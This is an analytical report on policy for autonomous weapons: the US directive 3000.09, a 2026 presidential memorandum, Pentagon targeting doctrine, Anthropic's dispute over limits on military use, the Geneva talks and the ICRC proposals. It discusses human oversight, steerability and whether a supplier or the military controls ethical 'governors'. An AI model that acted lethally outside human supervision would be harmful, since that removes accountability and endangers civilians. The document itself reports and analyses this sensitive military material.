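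An ethical check in the machine could help most here, because once the signal has gone, nothing else can stop the attack. The check could be much simpler than Arkin's full design. Galliott and Scholz's proposal, a weapon that turns away from a red cross or a person surrendering, fits this case quite well. However, the drone has a cheap camera and only a few seconds, and soldiers could pretend to surrender whenever they heard one. An army that is short of weapons may also dislike software that wastes a drone by mistake. But the drone already has to recognise a target, so recognising a large red cross is a fairly small addition.

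Even a small improvement could affect many people. By one estimate, drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. That figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

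This does not mean that a person must approve each attack, though many people, including Pentagon officials, have read it that way. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the 2016 survey experiments, corrected this misreading in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (2025). A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon in a particular place for a particular purpose, and the weapon may then choose among the targets it finds there.

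The directive also sets requirements for the weapon itself:

- It must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- It must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off.
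- Its technology and data must be open to audit by the relevant staff.

None of this requires a weapon to reason about morality. The requirement to stop outside the permitted time and area comes closest, but it is a built-in safety limit, which makes the weapon at most an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. The directive also requires any AI in the weapon to be consistent with the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, but these are mainly duties for the people who build and use the system. The "responsible" principle, for example, requires staff to exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for what the AI does.

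Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, but not from testing or the law of war. The table applies the directive's wording to American versions of the systems described above, but its classifications are not official.

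| System | Probable status | Needs the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot defending a base from missiles, with an operator supervising | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| Software that recommends people as targets | Not a weapon system | No, the directive doesn't apply |
| Drone that pursues a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Armed drone that finds and attacks its own targets | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

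None of the three main cases would have needed the senior review. Each exemption has a reason. For instance, a ship under missile attack has no time for deliberation, and a missile has no rights. But the Patriot killed people in aircraft that its software had mistaken for missiles, so an exemption for weapons that attack only objects depends on the weapon recognising those objects correctly.

The directive's gap for targeting software is the hardest to justify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. A bill from the House Armed Services Committee would similarly extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

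"Appropriate" judgement has no formal definition either. The US told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the term flexible on purpose, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. Some flexibility is sensible, since a weapon defending a ship in an empty ocean needs less supervision than one attacking vehicles in a town. But Just Security gives an example where the vagueness causes trouble. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which counts as selecting a specific group of targets, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it isn't clear that a person has still selected the targets, or that the commander would be responsible for a mistake.

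Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Pentagon can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law on when the Pentagon must notify it of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

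### The order to update it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. No updated directive appears to be public, and on 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 version as the Pentagon's policy.

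The memorandum gives little detail about the update's contents. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and in a way that respects the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which is to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers while making sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerable" means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they give it. Commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties.

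An ethical governor fits awkwardly with this, because it is meant to block some attacks that a commander wants. But the memorandum doesn't rule one out, since the system would still be steerable if the military chose the governor's rules and could change them.

In a letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops by mistake, and whether 90 days was enough time to analyse such risks. His concern is reasonable given the Patriot cases. He also suggested that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, to make an ally restrict American access to its bases.

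A Senate committee's draft defence bill would put more detailed rules into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would keep the standard of appropriate human judgement and also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

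The records and incident reports could be the most useful part. Investigators could reconstruct the Tornado's loss because the crew on the ground survived and two governments wanted answers. With a system like Lavender or a drone that destroys itself, a log may be the only evidence. But the bill's prospects are uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that the House had passed its own version, the Senate hadn't taken up the committee's, and both would expire if Congress didn't enact a final bill by 3 January 2027.

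### The targeting doctrine and the new command

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how commanders choose targets. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg News later obtained the text, and NDTV carried its story. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says that the speed of war and the enemy's own AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

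This isn't an order to build or use such weapons. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true of current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, so the Pentagon could change the practice without breaking its own policy.

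The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines for them, but it doesn't supply any. Whoever writes the guidelines will have to decide whether they are instructions for officers or rules for software. Nothing in the published extracts suggests they would be rules for software.

The revision also contains new material on reducing harm to civilians. Bloomberg noted that the revision appeared weeks after the Pentagon began investigating a strike on a primary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent mistakes, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to look at. Such a check needs no moral reasoning and could work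 with existing software, but it has much the same aim as a governor's prohibition on protected sites.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would build and supply drones and robots for the whole military. It doesn't yet exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the president can create a command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of its planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that officials want to nominate the commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October.

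The project's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that losses should cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, as saying, "Evidence will decide outcomes." They wrote in an October letter that the military would choose which systems to buy in quantity based on how they performed in competitions, exercises and combat.

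This is a good principle if the evidence includes civilian vehicles hit by mistake. A drone that hits 80 vehicles out of 100 looks better than one that hits 70, but if 10 of the 80 were civilian cars and the second drone hit none, both hit 70 military vehicles. A commander who counts only hits would choose the wrong drone. The published parts of the plan don't specify whether exercises will include civilians or who will count mistakes.

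### Anthropic and the right to set limits

The rules so far assume that the military decides what its machines may do. A dispute with the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may also set limits.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, under terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused to remove those exclusions. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures it had never before used against a prominent American technology firm. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

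Anthropic gave two reasons for its limit on weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also held that a human should make the final decision to use force.

The first is a claim about the product, which suppliers routinely make. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can state a maximum safe speed without claiming authority over the air force. The second is a moral position about how to fight, and it differs from American policy, since the directive allows autonomous weapons after review. The government can reasonably reply that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and that soldiers could be in danger if a supplier disabled a system during a battle.

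Anthropic can reply that it never asked to decide what the military did with other companies' products. A firm that declines to sell a service leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere or build it. That reply is strong when there are several good suppliers and weaker when there is only one.

The courts have disagreed so far. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the main designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

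Trump's June memorandum makes the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

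For machine ethics, this settles in practice who would control a governor. Suppose a company builds a drone that refuses to attack anyone who is surrendering. The Pentagon could buy the drone and keep the refusal, or request the refusal as a feature. The company couldn't add it in a later update without approval, or keep it working after the Pentagon wanted it removed. This protects the military's own soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind. But the refusal protects surrendering soldiers only as long as the military wants it to, and a government that decided to ignore the law of war could switch it off. Vanderelst and Winfield worried that hackers could reverse a robot's ethical rules, but the legitimate owner could do so more easily.

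### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. Their group of experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, which might or might not be legally binding.

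The convention's review conference met in November 2026 and gave the talks a two-year mandate. A mandate sets out what diplomats may work on and for how long. It doesn't restrict any weapon, so the law on autonomous weapons is unchanged. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

Before the conference, states were divided mainly over binding rules. In September 2025, 42 states told the group of experts, through Brazil, that its draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations. Austria and Mexico have also pressed for a treaty for years. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution encouraging progress towards negotiations, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

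Supporters of binding rules argue that the law of war governs attacks but doesn't specify how much control a person must keep over a machine that makes them. They say national policies can't fill this gap because governments word them differently and can change them at will. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the United States requires appropriate human judgement, Britain "appropriate human oversight", and NATO appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. Officers from three allies could supervise the same drone differently and all be following their own rules. Supporters also fear an arms race and the spread of cheap autonomous weapons to armed groups.

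Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient. The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments and national reviews. It has also argued that more precise weapons could reduce civilian deaths, and that a broad ban might prevent such improvements. India has called a binding treaty premature. Governments also worry about rivals. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

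The argument about precision is the best of these, and it is close to Arkin's. But it is a better argument for a ban that exempts weapons backed by good evidence than for having no new rules. The argument about existing law is correct, since bombing civilians is already illegal whoever or whatever aims the bomb, but it doesn't help a commander work out whether she may launch 50 drones to search a town for four hours.

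The ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the law of war, offered more specific answers in 2021. It recommended that states:

- ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- ban autonomous weapons that target people;
- limit all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and restrict how long, how widely and on what scale they operate;
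- allow their use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, and require human supervision with time to intervene.

Under these rules, the Patriot could still defend a base against missiles, but Russia couldn't use a V2U that chose soldiers as targets on its own. A drone following a target chosen by its pilot would probably fall outside the rules, because the ICRC's definition covers weapons that select their own targets. Lavender would probably fall outside them too, because officers approved each name. The proposal therefore deals well with the weapons people usually imagine, but it hardly addresses software such as Lavender, which may have affected the most people.

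The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people makes no exception for good moral decisions, so it would cover even a drone that had outperformed soldiers at telling fighters from civilians. The ICRC's reasons are partly ethical, because it thinks software shouldn't decide who lives. Someone who accepts Arkin's hypothesis would call the ban too strict. But the ICRC's limits on place, time and type of target resemble the narrow missions to which Arkin would restrict a robot, and they can be applied before anyone has solved the problem of recognising civilians.

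### What the policies depend on

Under all of these rules, official and proposed, people make the moral decisions, testing shows whether the weapon does what they intended, and the law determines who is responsible for the result. The machine has to be predictable and stop when told to. DARPA's ASIMOV program is a partial exception because it tries to measure how well a system performs on ethically difficult missions. But it is a research program, and no policy described here requires a weapon to pass such a test.

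This choice is defensible because in two of the three cases above, better identification, stricter limits or more time would have helped more than moral reasoning in the machine. But it works only if the judgement and testing actually take place, and recent evidence on that is discouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon puts its "responsible AI" policy into practice. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February.

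The office that oversees the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

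GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage, but the answers about monitoring matter because that is how an army would discover a problem like the Patriot's.

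The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that runs operational tests by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, although the Senate committee's bill would give that office more work on autonomous weapons. An inspector general's review in May found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that a platform for collecting data on such harm had lost its funding.

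Machine ethicists could take this as an argument for their approach, since a governor inside a weapon keeps working when an office is understaffed. But the governor would need testing like any other component, and somebody would have to write and update its rules and investigate when it allowed an attack it should have stopped.
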